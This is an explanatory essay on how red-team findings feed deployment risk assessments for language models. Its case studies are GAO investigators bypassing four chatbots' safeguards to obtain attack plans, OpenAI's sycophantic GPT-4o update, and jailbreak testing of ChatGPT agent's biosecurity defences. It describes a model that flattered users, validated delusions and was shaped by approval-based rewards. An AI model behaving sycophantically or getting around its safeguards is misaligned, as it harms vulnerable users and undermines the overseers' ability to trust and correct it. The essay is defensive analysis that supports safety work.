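# From red-team findings to deployment risk assessment for language models

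## What a red-team finding shows and what a risk assessment needs

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make an AI system fail or cause harm. Companies red-team their large language models before release, and governments and outside researchers also red-team models. A deployment risk assessment is a judgement about how often a model will fail in one particular use, who will cause the failures, what harm will follow, and whether the people responsible can accept the remaining risk. Red-teaming provides part of the evidence for that judgement.

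### A covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with planning attacks, without telling the developers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 16 October 2026 and released on 18 November, reports that two platforms produced information for a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and the other two produced information for an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards on all four platforms refused requests, deleted information or suspended accounts, but the investigators bypassed them with common techniques and had a plan from each platform in under 12 hours. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and noted that the underlying information was not new.

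GAO withheld the prompts, the bypass methods and the name of the platform behind each plan. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO ran four tests, one per platform. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, objected that so few trials could not reach statistical significance or support a comparison between platforms. GAO agreed, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans.

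Suppose a bank has built a customer-service assistant on one of these four models. It can conclude that persistent people using known techniques could defeat the safeguards of popular consumer chatbots in spring 2026. If the bank had relied only on the model's refusals, that is reason enough to add other barriers. The bank cannot tell which plan came from its own supplier's model, how many tries failed for each that worked, or whether its assistant, with its own instructions and filters, would fail in the same way. It also cannot rerun the test. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* notes that Anthropic itself had to ask GAO for more detail to reproduce the results.

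### Terms

A *finding* is a recorded failure from red-teaming and the conditions under which it occurred: the model version, its settings, the prompts, the number of attempts and the rule the testers used to classify the result as a failure. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in a test that produced the unwanted behaviour. A *threat model* is an explicit description of who might cause harm, how and with what resources. A *safeguard* is any measure that prevents, detects or limits a failure, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its output, monitoring accounts or limiting what the system may do. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

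What the red team tested matters as much as the result. A *model* is the trained system. A *product* wraps the model in instructions, filters, a search function or access to other software. A *deployment* is that product in use in one organisation, with its users, data and permissions. The *developer* trains and releases the model, and the *deployer* puts it to use. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticise AI red-teams for concentrating on the model and neglecting the rest. They propose red-teaming that starts before anyone has written code, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continues through design, data and maintenance until the system is retired.

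### Severity and operational risk

A model that someone can talk into giving false medical advice has the same flaw in a fantasy game as in a clinic's patient portal, but the consequences differ greatly. Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, distinguishes severity from operational risk. *Severity* is how bad a failure is in itself, which testers can judge without knowing the deployment. *Operational risk* is the likelihood and size of harm from a system in a particular deployment.

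His procedure moves from one to the other in two stages. An evaluator first treats the model as a black box, runs automated attack tools against it and scores the failures on a scale inspired by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws. The evaluator already considers rough context at this stage, such as the age of likely users or whether the sector is health or education. In the second, "grey-box" stage, the evaluator still cannot see inside the model but knows the deployer's rules, users, data sources and business, and tests the application against them. This approach suits deployers, who can rarely inspect a supplier's model but can inspect their own application. However, the procedure is a proposal, and the paper contains no trial of it.

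Pinacho-Davidson scores a failure as most severe when it appears in ordinary conversation, because users may encounter it by accident, and as less severe when it takes deliberate manipulation. This is sensible for accidental harm but could mislead for the misuse that GAO had in mind, since a person planning an attack will manipulate the model deliberately. An assessor does better to record the danger of the output separately from the effort needed to produce it, and to combine them only once there is a threat model.

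### Five questions to ask of a finding

1. How often does it recur? GAO counted one success per platform. OpenAI judged that three ChatGPT responses fell short of its policies, FedScoop reported, while IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) puts the responses under review at 325. If both figures describe the same set, ChatGPT failed in about 1% of responses by OpenAI's standard and in the only test by GAO's. An assessor who skips this question cannot tell a rare lapse from a reliable method.

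2. How far does the test match the deployment? The investigators used consumer versions available that spring, among them Claude 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). OpenAI later replayed the requests on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals, a result that GAO did not verify. Without this question a deployer may import a danger that its product does not have, or miss one that arises from its own data and connections.

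3. Who would cause it, and at what effort? GAO warned that the time needed would vary with the topic and the user's experience. SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, added that it moderates accounts differently and that the paid US accounts in the test counted as lower risk. A deployer who leaves this out may spend its budget on an expert attacker who never comes while ordinary customers run into a simpler failure every day.

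4. What harm does it add? The term for this is *uplift*: how much more likely or more harmful an attempt becomes because the person has the model. Anthropic pointed out that GAO had no comparison group working without a chatbot. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed lay outside its scope. Its own summary nevertheless contrasts "hours" with "weeks or months", and the tests give no support for the size of that gap. Skipping the question leads people to blame the model for what a library would have supplied, or to wave away a real saving of time because the facts were already public.

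5. Who decides on the remaining risk, and by what threshold? GAO usually addresses recommendations to federal agencies. Here it made none, because the platforms belong to private companies, and Kevin Walsh, one of the report's authors, called the next step "almost a society or a civilization question". Where nobody has this duty, a finding circulates and the system stays as it was. Where nobody has set the threshold in advance, the people who want to launch can choose one that the result happens to meet.

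### From a finding to expected harm

A simple formula connects most of these questions:

*expected harm per year = exposures × chance of failure × chance that safeguards miss it × harm per failure*

Exposures are the occasions in a year when the failure could occur. For an accidental failure, these may be all conversations of a certain kind. For misuse, they are the attempts by people who mean harm. Red-teaming cannot show how many exposures there will be, because the testers choose how often to attack. The number has to come from usage logs, past incidents, or intelligence about criminals and their interests.

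The chance of failure is the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour on one such occasion. Red-teaming helps most with this estimate, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the attack success rate often does not measure it. Most published rates are the share of goals achieved, with several tries at each goal. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, so a request that works once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392. One published comparison gave one attack method 392 tries per request and its rival only one, reported success rates of 89% and 31%, and presented the gap as proof that the first method was better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a set of unaltered requests to Llama 2, an older open model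 from Meta, 50 times each at a setting that makes its answers more random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests, not far below the 88% that other researchers had reported for their best specialised attack, although the two teams used different judges.

The figure a deployer needs depends on the threat model. The single-try probability applies to a customer who asks once, but for an attacker who can retry many times for free without losing the account, the risk is closer to the probability that at least one try succeeds.

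Scoring can also distort the failure rate. Testers commonly use a second program, the judge, to decide whether an answer counts as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both actually fail half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge overcounts failures on one system and undercounts them on the other, which produces measured rates of 60% and 46%. The test requests themselves may also be harmless. In one widely used set, the researchers found that only one of ten "political" requests would clearly have led to a violation of the OpenAI policy the set was meant to test, if answered.

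The third factor is the chance that the remaining safeguards fail to stop or contain a failure that has already happened. Red-teaming can estimate this if testers attack the whole product with its defences on, and the estimate is better if they also attack a version without them. Some safeguards work too slowly to show in a short test. IBTimes UK reported that one company suspended a GAO investigator's account only after the testing had ended, but a suspension that late would still matter against an attacker who needed several more weeks to prepare. The assessor must also count each safeguard only once. If the model's refusals have already lowered the chance of failure, they cannot also lower this factor.

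Harm per failure is the average damage when a failure gets through, minus the damage that would have happened without the model. Red-teaming shows what a model outputs but seldom shows the consequences. GAO, for example, assessed whether the information could assist planning, and did not claim that an attack would succeed. Some of the output contained inaccurate maps, and one proposed date did not match any scheduled event. Estimating harm requires specialists in the relevant field, records of past incidents, and experiments that compare people with and without access to the model.

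Multiplying four averages works only if the factors are uncorrelated, which they aren't in misuse, because the people who try hardest to defeat safeguards are probably also those who intend the most damage. Running the calculation separately for each threat model and adding the results addresses this. Even then, a thousand small harms and one rare disaster count equally in the total if their expected harm is the same, so whoever sets the threshold may want a separate limit for rare disasters. Failures too rare to appear in any test require separate statistical methods.

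### From war games to model testing

The "red" in "red team" comes from a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. In the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the National Security Agency brought the idea to computer systems in the 1980s, using independent evaluators who imitated attackers. These exercises tested plans or organisations as much as machines.

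AI developers adopted the term "red-teaming" and applied it mostly to models. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming event to date, and a US executive order on AI mentioned the practice eight times. The order defined it as structured testing to find flaws, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers", but did not specify who should test, what they should test for, or what should happen afterwards.

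In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them run by developers, and 104 research papers. Some teams of experts worked for six or seven months before a release, while crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to stay with whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful output. All six uncovered problematic behaviour, much of it missed by more systematic tests, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues concluded that red-teaming is useful, but that offering it as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater". Their evidence consists of what companies chose to disclose, so it may understate what went on internally. It still shows that an outsider could learn little from a company's statement that it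 had red-teamed its model.

Participants from academia, government and industry came to a similar view at a workshop in December 2024. They acknowledged that no best practices existed for red-teaming, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025). CSET described a red-teaming result as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions. A result can prove that a weakness exists, but not that a system has none. CSET wanted testers to attack whole systems and to supplement red-teaming with limited releases to real users. It also asked a standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to collect and publish good practice.

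Since then researchers have turned parts of this criticism into working rules. Chouldechova and colleagues now say that two success rates are comparable only if both estimate the same quantity and measure it validly. They ask testers to define success in advance and to report the judge's errors for each system and each method of attack. However, the studies they reviewed still often defined the success rate ambiguously, and the published code often left out the calculation. Pinacho-Davidson's proposal extends the assessment to the deployment, where CSET had found limited testing. The GAO exercise differs in another way from the testing the executive order described, because a public body tested finished products without their developers' cooperation. Its independence is an improvement over the company exercises of 2022 and 2023, but outsiders still cannot check or repeat the result.

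## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' doubts that did not stop a launch

GAO's investigators tested chatbots from the outside and had no say in their release. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's own expert testers tried an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, before its release. Some of them thought the new version behaved oddly. OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it four days later.

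The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with users excessively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) says the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

### The review before launch

OpenAI's engineers tested many small changes to the model separately and then combined them into one candidate for release. OpenAI described the checks that each candidate went through:

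| Check | What it covered | Power over the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | None stated; OpenAI used them to estimate usefulness |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experienced model designers talked to the model and judged its behaviour | None stated; a "human sanity check" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Could block a launch, but tests of hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress |
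| Red-teaming, inside and outside the company | Known harms and new risks, only for frontier models and risky new product features | Part of the safety evaluations |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of real users | None stated; informed the final decision |

The tests that could block a launch therefore mostly measured whether people with bad intentions could misuse the model, but a sycophantic model can also harm someone who is only asking for advice.

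The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reported that OpenAI ran A/B tests on a handful of versions with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The offline evaluations also looked good. Doubts came only from the spot checks, in which some testers told the company that the model "felt" slightly off.

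The two accounts differ on how clear that doubt was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem but nobody recorded it in the formal review. But if the reporters are right, OpenAI's staff knew what was wrong with the model before the launch, and "felt slightly off" understates their warning.

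The testers were doing spot checks, not deliberately trying to make the model fail, and OpenAI's account describes no red-team exercise on this update. The case still matters for red-teaming because red-teamers often report their findings in the same form, as an expert's description with a few examples and no failure rate. Whoever decides on the launch then has to weigh that description against many good scores.

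### Release and rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites one of the more serious reports, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT congratulated the user for speaking the truth.

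Late on Sunday 27 April, to reduce the damage quickly, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Nobody has published an estimate of the harm those few days caused. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died, but the cases are not confined to this update. The sycophancy also predated it. The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March, and Altman wrote that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science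 and coding. After the rollback, hundreds of millions of people were using a version that was still sycophantic, though less so.

### Why the doubt did not count

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the spot checks. That is fair, and the evaluation and test results should not have carried much weight against the testers' concern, because none of them measured it.

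OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy, but no test in the launch review measured it. Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions that OpenAI could have used. Without such a test, the testers could not show how often the model flattered people or how much worse it was than its predecessor.

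The A/B result was also close to circular. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of those that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that its changes, taken together, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B tests also counted thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to flatter would score well on them whether or not it gave better advice, so a good result was not evidence against the testers' concern.

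Daily return rates have a similar weakness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 ChatGPT users for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may simply use chatbots more, but the correlation is still a reason not to treat frequent use as proof of benefit. Averages can also hide harm to a few people. OpenAI later found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be seven people in an A/B test of 10,000, too few to shift an average rating.

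A Wall Street Journal report, quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, says some staff had warned earlier that overusing such user signals could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept relying on them because users liked the results.

OpenAI had also not settled beforehand how many testers would have to object, or how serious the behaviour would have to be, to stop a launch. It asked itself whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Put that way, launching was the default and the testers had to justify a delay. In its account, OpenAI names no one who had to resolve the testers' doubts before the launch. In July 2025, Georgetown Law was still asking who had authorised the release and what performance was required for it.

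### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI's main promise was to explicitly approve model behaviour for every launch and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block one. It committed to block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to evaluate sycophancy, give spot checks more weight, run an "alpha" test with volunteers before some launches, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

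OpenAI did publish a sycophancy evaluation that August, in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a set of conversations resembling real use, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, the kind of test that had failed to reveal it in April, and found that it fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. These results are good evidence of improvement but weaker evidence that the remaining level was acceptable, since OpenAI gave neither the share of real answers that were still sycophantic nor a score that would have stopped the launch. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy the scorer.

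In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted. OpenAI added an evaluation of emotional reliance at the same time.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a method that would have helped the testers of April 2025. OpenAI took recent conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had the new model write a new final answer to each, and labeled the results with an automated grader. It estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's answers would comply with its harassment policy before any other safeguard acted, which leaves about 47 violations in 100,000. The same procedure could estimate how often a model flatters people too much. However, the card's baseline safety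 evaluations include no sycophancy score, and OpenAI used the method mainly to check whether the new model was worse than the old one. If the old model is already too sycophantic, as GG was, a new one can pass that check and still be unacceptable.

There is much less public evidence about OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative signals. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not arranged independent verification of its changes. OpenAI did shelve a release in 2026 after alignment tests, but a launch where the tests look good and only the experts have doubts is a harder case.

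Commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red" to focus the company on improving ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had tried to replace GPT-4o in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers when users protested, and did not withdraw it until February 2026. By then officials had said in internal meetings that they found its potential for harm difficult to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. Anyone who wanted to hold back a popular but worrying model would have been arguing against a written growth target,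 though none of this proves that OpenAI broke its promise.

Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported that the attorneys general of 42 states demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy in June 2026. Those records could show who approved the April 2025 update and why. Eight states sued the company in October, alleging among other things that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that reinforce dangerous beliefs. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has established those allegations.

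### When should a doubt stop a launch?

OpenAI's decision looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, points out that models which feel strange are common and that it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with them. For instance, many programmers thought Anthropic's Claude 3.7 behaved more oddly than its predecessor, but he considers its problems minor. He estimates that a developer looks at hundreds of signals before a release. If there were 200 and each gave a false alarm for 5% of sound models, a sound model would set off ten alarms on average, and a rule that any alarm blocks the launch would stop almost every release. Testers might also stop reporting small doubts if each one meant a fight over the release date.

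Lambert is right about a veto, but a tester's doubt could instead trigger a short delay in which someone has to investigate it. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Even if testers had objected to every one and each objection had delayed the release by a week, the delays would have totaled five weeks.

A week is enough to measure a large change. Suppose 5% of the old model's answers are sycophantic and the testers suspect the new model has doubled the rate. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a test would need about 430 answers from each model to detect that doubling four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that the judge scoring the answers makes few errors and treats both models alike. Defining sycophancy well enough to score it is the hard part, so testers should hand over the conversations that bothered them along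 with their verdict.

Some doubts will be hard to measure, and the rule needs a default for them. One reasonable choice is to hold the release if several testers independently report behaviour that the developer's own rules forbid, and otherwise to try the model on a small group first. OpenAI's alpha phase could provide that group, but volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, and people in the April A/B test liked the flattery. The developer would have to ask them about the specific worry or read samples of their conversations, because asking only for a general rating would repeat the original mistake. A named person who is not responsible for usage targets should make the final decision and, if the release goes ahead, record the reasons.

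This rule would probably have caught HH. The Model Spec forbade the behaviour, the team responsible for tone had identified it, and the effect was so strong that ordinary users noticed it immediately. But if OpenAI had only compared HH with GG, which was already too sycophantic, it might have toned HH down only to GG's level. To prevent that, OpenAI would also have needed to set a fixed limit, before it saw the results, on how much sycophancy it would accept in any model.

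## ChatGPT agent, July 2025: what remains after the reported flaws are fixed

Less than three months after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses websites, runs code and acts on the user's behalf. This time, outside testers' findings changed the product before release. The testers extracted dangerous biological information from early versions, and OpenAI fixed the flaws it accepted as real. After those fixes, there was still little public evidence about how many flaws remained undiscovered.

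### How findings reach a launch decision

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's usual procedure. Staff first use early evaluations and threat models to decide which risks to test, and choose testers to match. They prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, but were more concerned with misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. They then decide which version to give the testers. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model can do, while testing a nearly finished product shows which safeguards fail. Only the released product has every defence that users meet, including account bans.

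Each tester records the prompts and answers, the type of problem, a risk rating and the reasons for the rating. Staff then check whether the answer breaks an existing policy and, if no policy covers it, decide whether to write one. Staff can also use the prompts to build an automated evaluation. After testers got DALL-E 3 to produce sexual content, self-harm imagery and misleading pictures, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write many more requests like theirs. A classifier then checked whether the system refused or rewrote the forbidden ones. OpenAI can repeat such a test on later models with little extra work.

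Ahmad and colleagues are vaguer about how findings lead to a decision. They call red-teaming one input to risk assessment and warn that its results go out of date as models change. They write that it needs "externally specified thresholds" but propose none. OpenAI sets its own thresholds for the gravest risks and publishes them separately.

### The High level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement that require special safeguards. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches *High* if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It reaches *Critical* if it enables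 an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making one without human intervention once someone connects it to equipment. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying a High model and while developing a Critical one.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The testers who doubted the GPT-4o update had no comparable process to support them. However, the safeguards only have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI does not quantify that phrase. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard very vague and says it is unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

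OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models were already close to the High threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together be enough for a model to cross it.

The capability tests gave mixed results. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio chose ten questions that require an extensive literature search and that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. On 15 hard virology questions, it did no better than o3. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that OpenAI had trained not to refuse. They thought it could greatly speed up work for people with laboratory experience, but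 it made mistakes that could delay even a semi-experienced person by months.

OpenAI had previously relied on its models being too weak to pose such a risk. Once it took the precaution of treating the agent as High, the case for launching depended on the safeguards, and therefore on how well red-teamers had tested them.

### What the testers found

OpenAI built several layers of defence. It trained the agent to refuse to help with weapons and to give only general answers about research that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a second model checks them for dangerous content, which it can block. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for users to ban. OpenAI worried most about a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a class of forbidden requests.

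| Testers | Version tested | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 experienced red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety | Pre-release product with early filters | Hours not given | 179 submissions, 16 of them above OpenAI's internal risk thresholds |
| FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation | ChatGPT agent | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial flaws, which defeated some layers but not all |
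| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body | Prototypes, at first with o3 | Four rounds of testing and repair | Seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent |
| Contractors with backgrounds in science or technology, but not biology | Pre-release product | Two 60-minute quizzes each, one with the agent and one without | No large gain in scores |

The red-teamers considered 110 of their 179 submissions unsafe. They submitted the other 69 as safe but worth a look, including 25 cases where the agent had been too cautious. The 9% obtained by dividing 16 by 179 is not an attack success rate, because the testers submitted only what they thought worth reporting and OpenAI does not give the number of attempts. OpenAI patched some of the 16 and decided after manual review that the others were allowed content, but it does not say how many were in each group.

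FAR.AI found the agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the defence relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, and that this monitoring could become a single point of failure.

In the novice test, average scores on a quiz about the toxin abrin were 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On a quiz about anthrax, they were 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect. If the groups are treated as independent, the published error margins are compatible with a gain of up to 15 percentage points on the abrin quiz.

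### UK AISI's inside access

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, models without some of the usual refusals, and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that the testers could examine others separately, and it suspended account bans. The two teams met about once a week, starting in May.

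UK AISI could read why the monitor blocked an answer and try again, while an outsider has to guess, and each wrong guess may make a ban more likely. The seven attacks UK AISI found therefore prove that the weaknesses existed, but not that a criminal could have found even one of them in the same time. Still, anyone who discovered one by luck or patience could have passed it on to people with no skill. An assessor should record the testers' access along with the finding, because discovering an attack may take far more effort than using it.

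If a team with this access attacked the final version for weeks and found nothing, that would be much better evidence of safety than 40 unsuccessful hours by outsiders. OpenAI does not report such a result. It reports the institute's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger, and that towards the end, developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. This is real progress, although it suggests that the institute could still find such attacks. The work also continued until the release of GPT-5 in August, so the description may not fit the agent at its launch.

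### Why the count stops being useful

The seven universal attacks showed that the early versions were vulnerable. Once OpenAI had blocked all seven, the count was only weak evidence about the version people used. Suppose one product has seven such flaws and testers find them all, while another has 70 and testers find seven. Both developers can say they fixed every reported flaw, but the second product still has 63. A high count might even be a good sign if it came from unusually thorough testing.

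After patching a flaw, a developer should at least have the testers try again, because a patch may block the prompts in a report but miss the same idea in other words. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had patched the seven attacks and would share the updated system with UK AISI for further testing, so it published the card without a retest result. Some flaws also need more than a patch. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that when government testers built a universal jailbreak that evaded its detection, it restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

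Automated evaluations built from old findings can check whether known attacks have stopped working, but they don't measure how soon a skilled person would think of a new one. On prompts from the biology red-teamers, the agent's release candidate gave a safe answer 87.9% of the time before any filter acted, compared with 77.9% for the older o4-mini.

A better measure is how much effort testers need to find the next flaw after the latest repair. If the first universal attacks took 20 hours each and the most recent took 200, the repairs are working, but if each still takes 20, many flaws probably remain. UK AISI's four rounds of testing could have provided this information, but OpenAI published neither the hours nor the number of attacks found in each round.

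The developer also needs fresh testers, because a team that has spent two months on a system has already tried its best ideas. The overlap between two teams' findings can help estimate how many flaws remain, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If two teams independently test the same unpatched version and find seven and six flaws, with four in common, the estimated total is 7 × 6 / 4, or between ten and eleven, of which the teams have found nine. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, and both teams tend to miss the hardest ones.

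Other evidence has to come from the product in use. The Preparedness Framework suggests measuring how common jailbreaks were in past deployments, how long OpenAI takes to patch a new one, and how many accounts a red-teamer can create without detection. The system card gives none of these figures for the agent. OpenAI did send two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process, and staff banned every red-teamer who had been active. This shows that the process can catch people who attack the product constantly, but OpenAI does not say how much the red-teamers had obtained before they were banned. The clearest repair time OpenAI has published is for a different kind of problem. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation told OpenAI about two flaws that would have let an attacker take over the agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

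### OpenAI's case for launching

OpenAI acknowledged that new universal jailbreaks might emerge after launch but argued that the residual risk was acceptable. It reasoned that finding one would be difficult and that users who tried might be banned or reported to the police. It also expected to hear of publicly discovered jailbreaks and fix them quickly. This argument relies on OpenAI's threat model, in which someone making a biological weapon would have to keep returning to the agent for weeks or months. If that is correct, a jailbreak that works for two days would be of limited use to them.

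This reasoning is sounder than a promise of perfect refusals, because it can survive the discovery of a new flaw. It also makes sense to have several layers, although the benefit depends on whether they fail together. On the red-teamers' hard prompts, the agent itself gave an unsafe answer 12.1% of the time. The first filter missed 4% of biology content, and the second missed 16.2% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set. If all these failures were independent, about 2.4% of such prompts would produce a dangerous answer that reached the user:

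*0.121 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024*

But a disguise that works on the agent may also work on the filters. If it always did, the rate would return to 12.1%. Even at 2.4%, someone who made 29 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. The three rates come from different test sets, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how much OpenAI's case depends on catching persistent users and repairing flaws quickly. OpenAI published the least evidence for those two parts of its case.

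OpenAI expects to learn about jailbreaks that are discovered *publicly*, but a person planning an attack has every reason to keep a working method secret. OpenAI also looks for jailbreaks in its own traffic, but a method that evades the monitors might escape that search too. Someone could also collect harmless-looking pieces of information over many sessions. OpenAI called this risk low because novices had gained no significant advantage in its test, but those novices had an hour per quiz, while the threat model assumes weeks or months.

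Teran praised OpenAI's precaution and openness in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation. But she asked how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop malicious users. The system card did not contain enough information to answer these questions. Because OpenAI had dealt with every reported flaw above its thresholds, outsiders could not tell whether an expert would need an afternoon or a year to find the next serious one.

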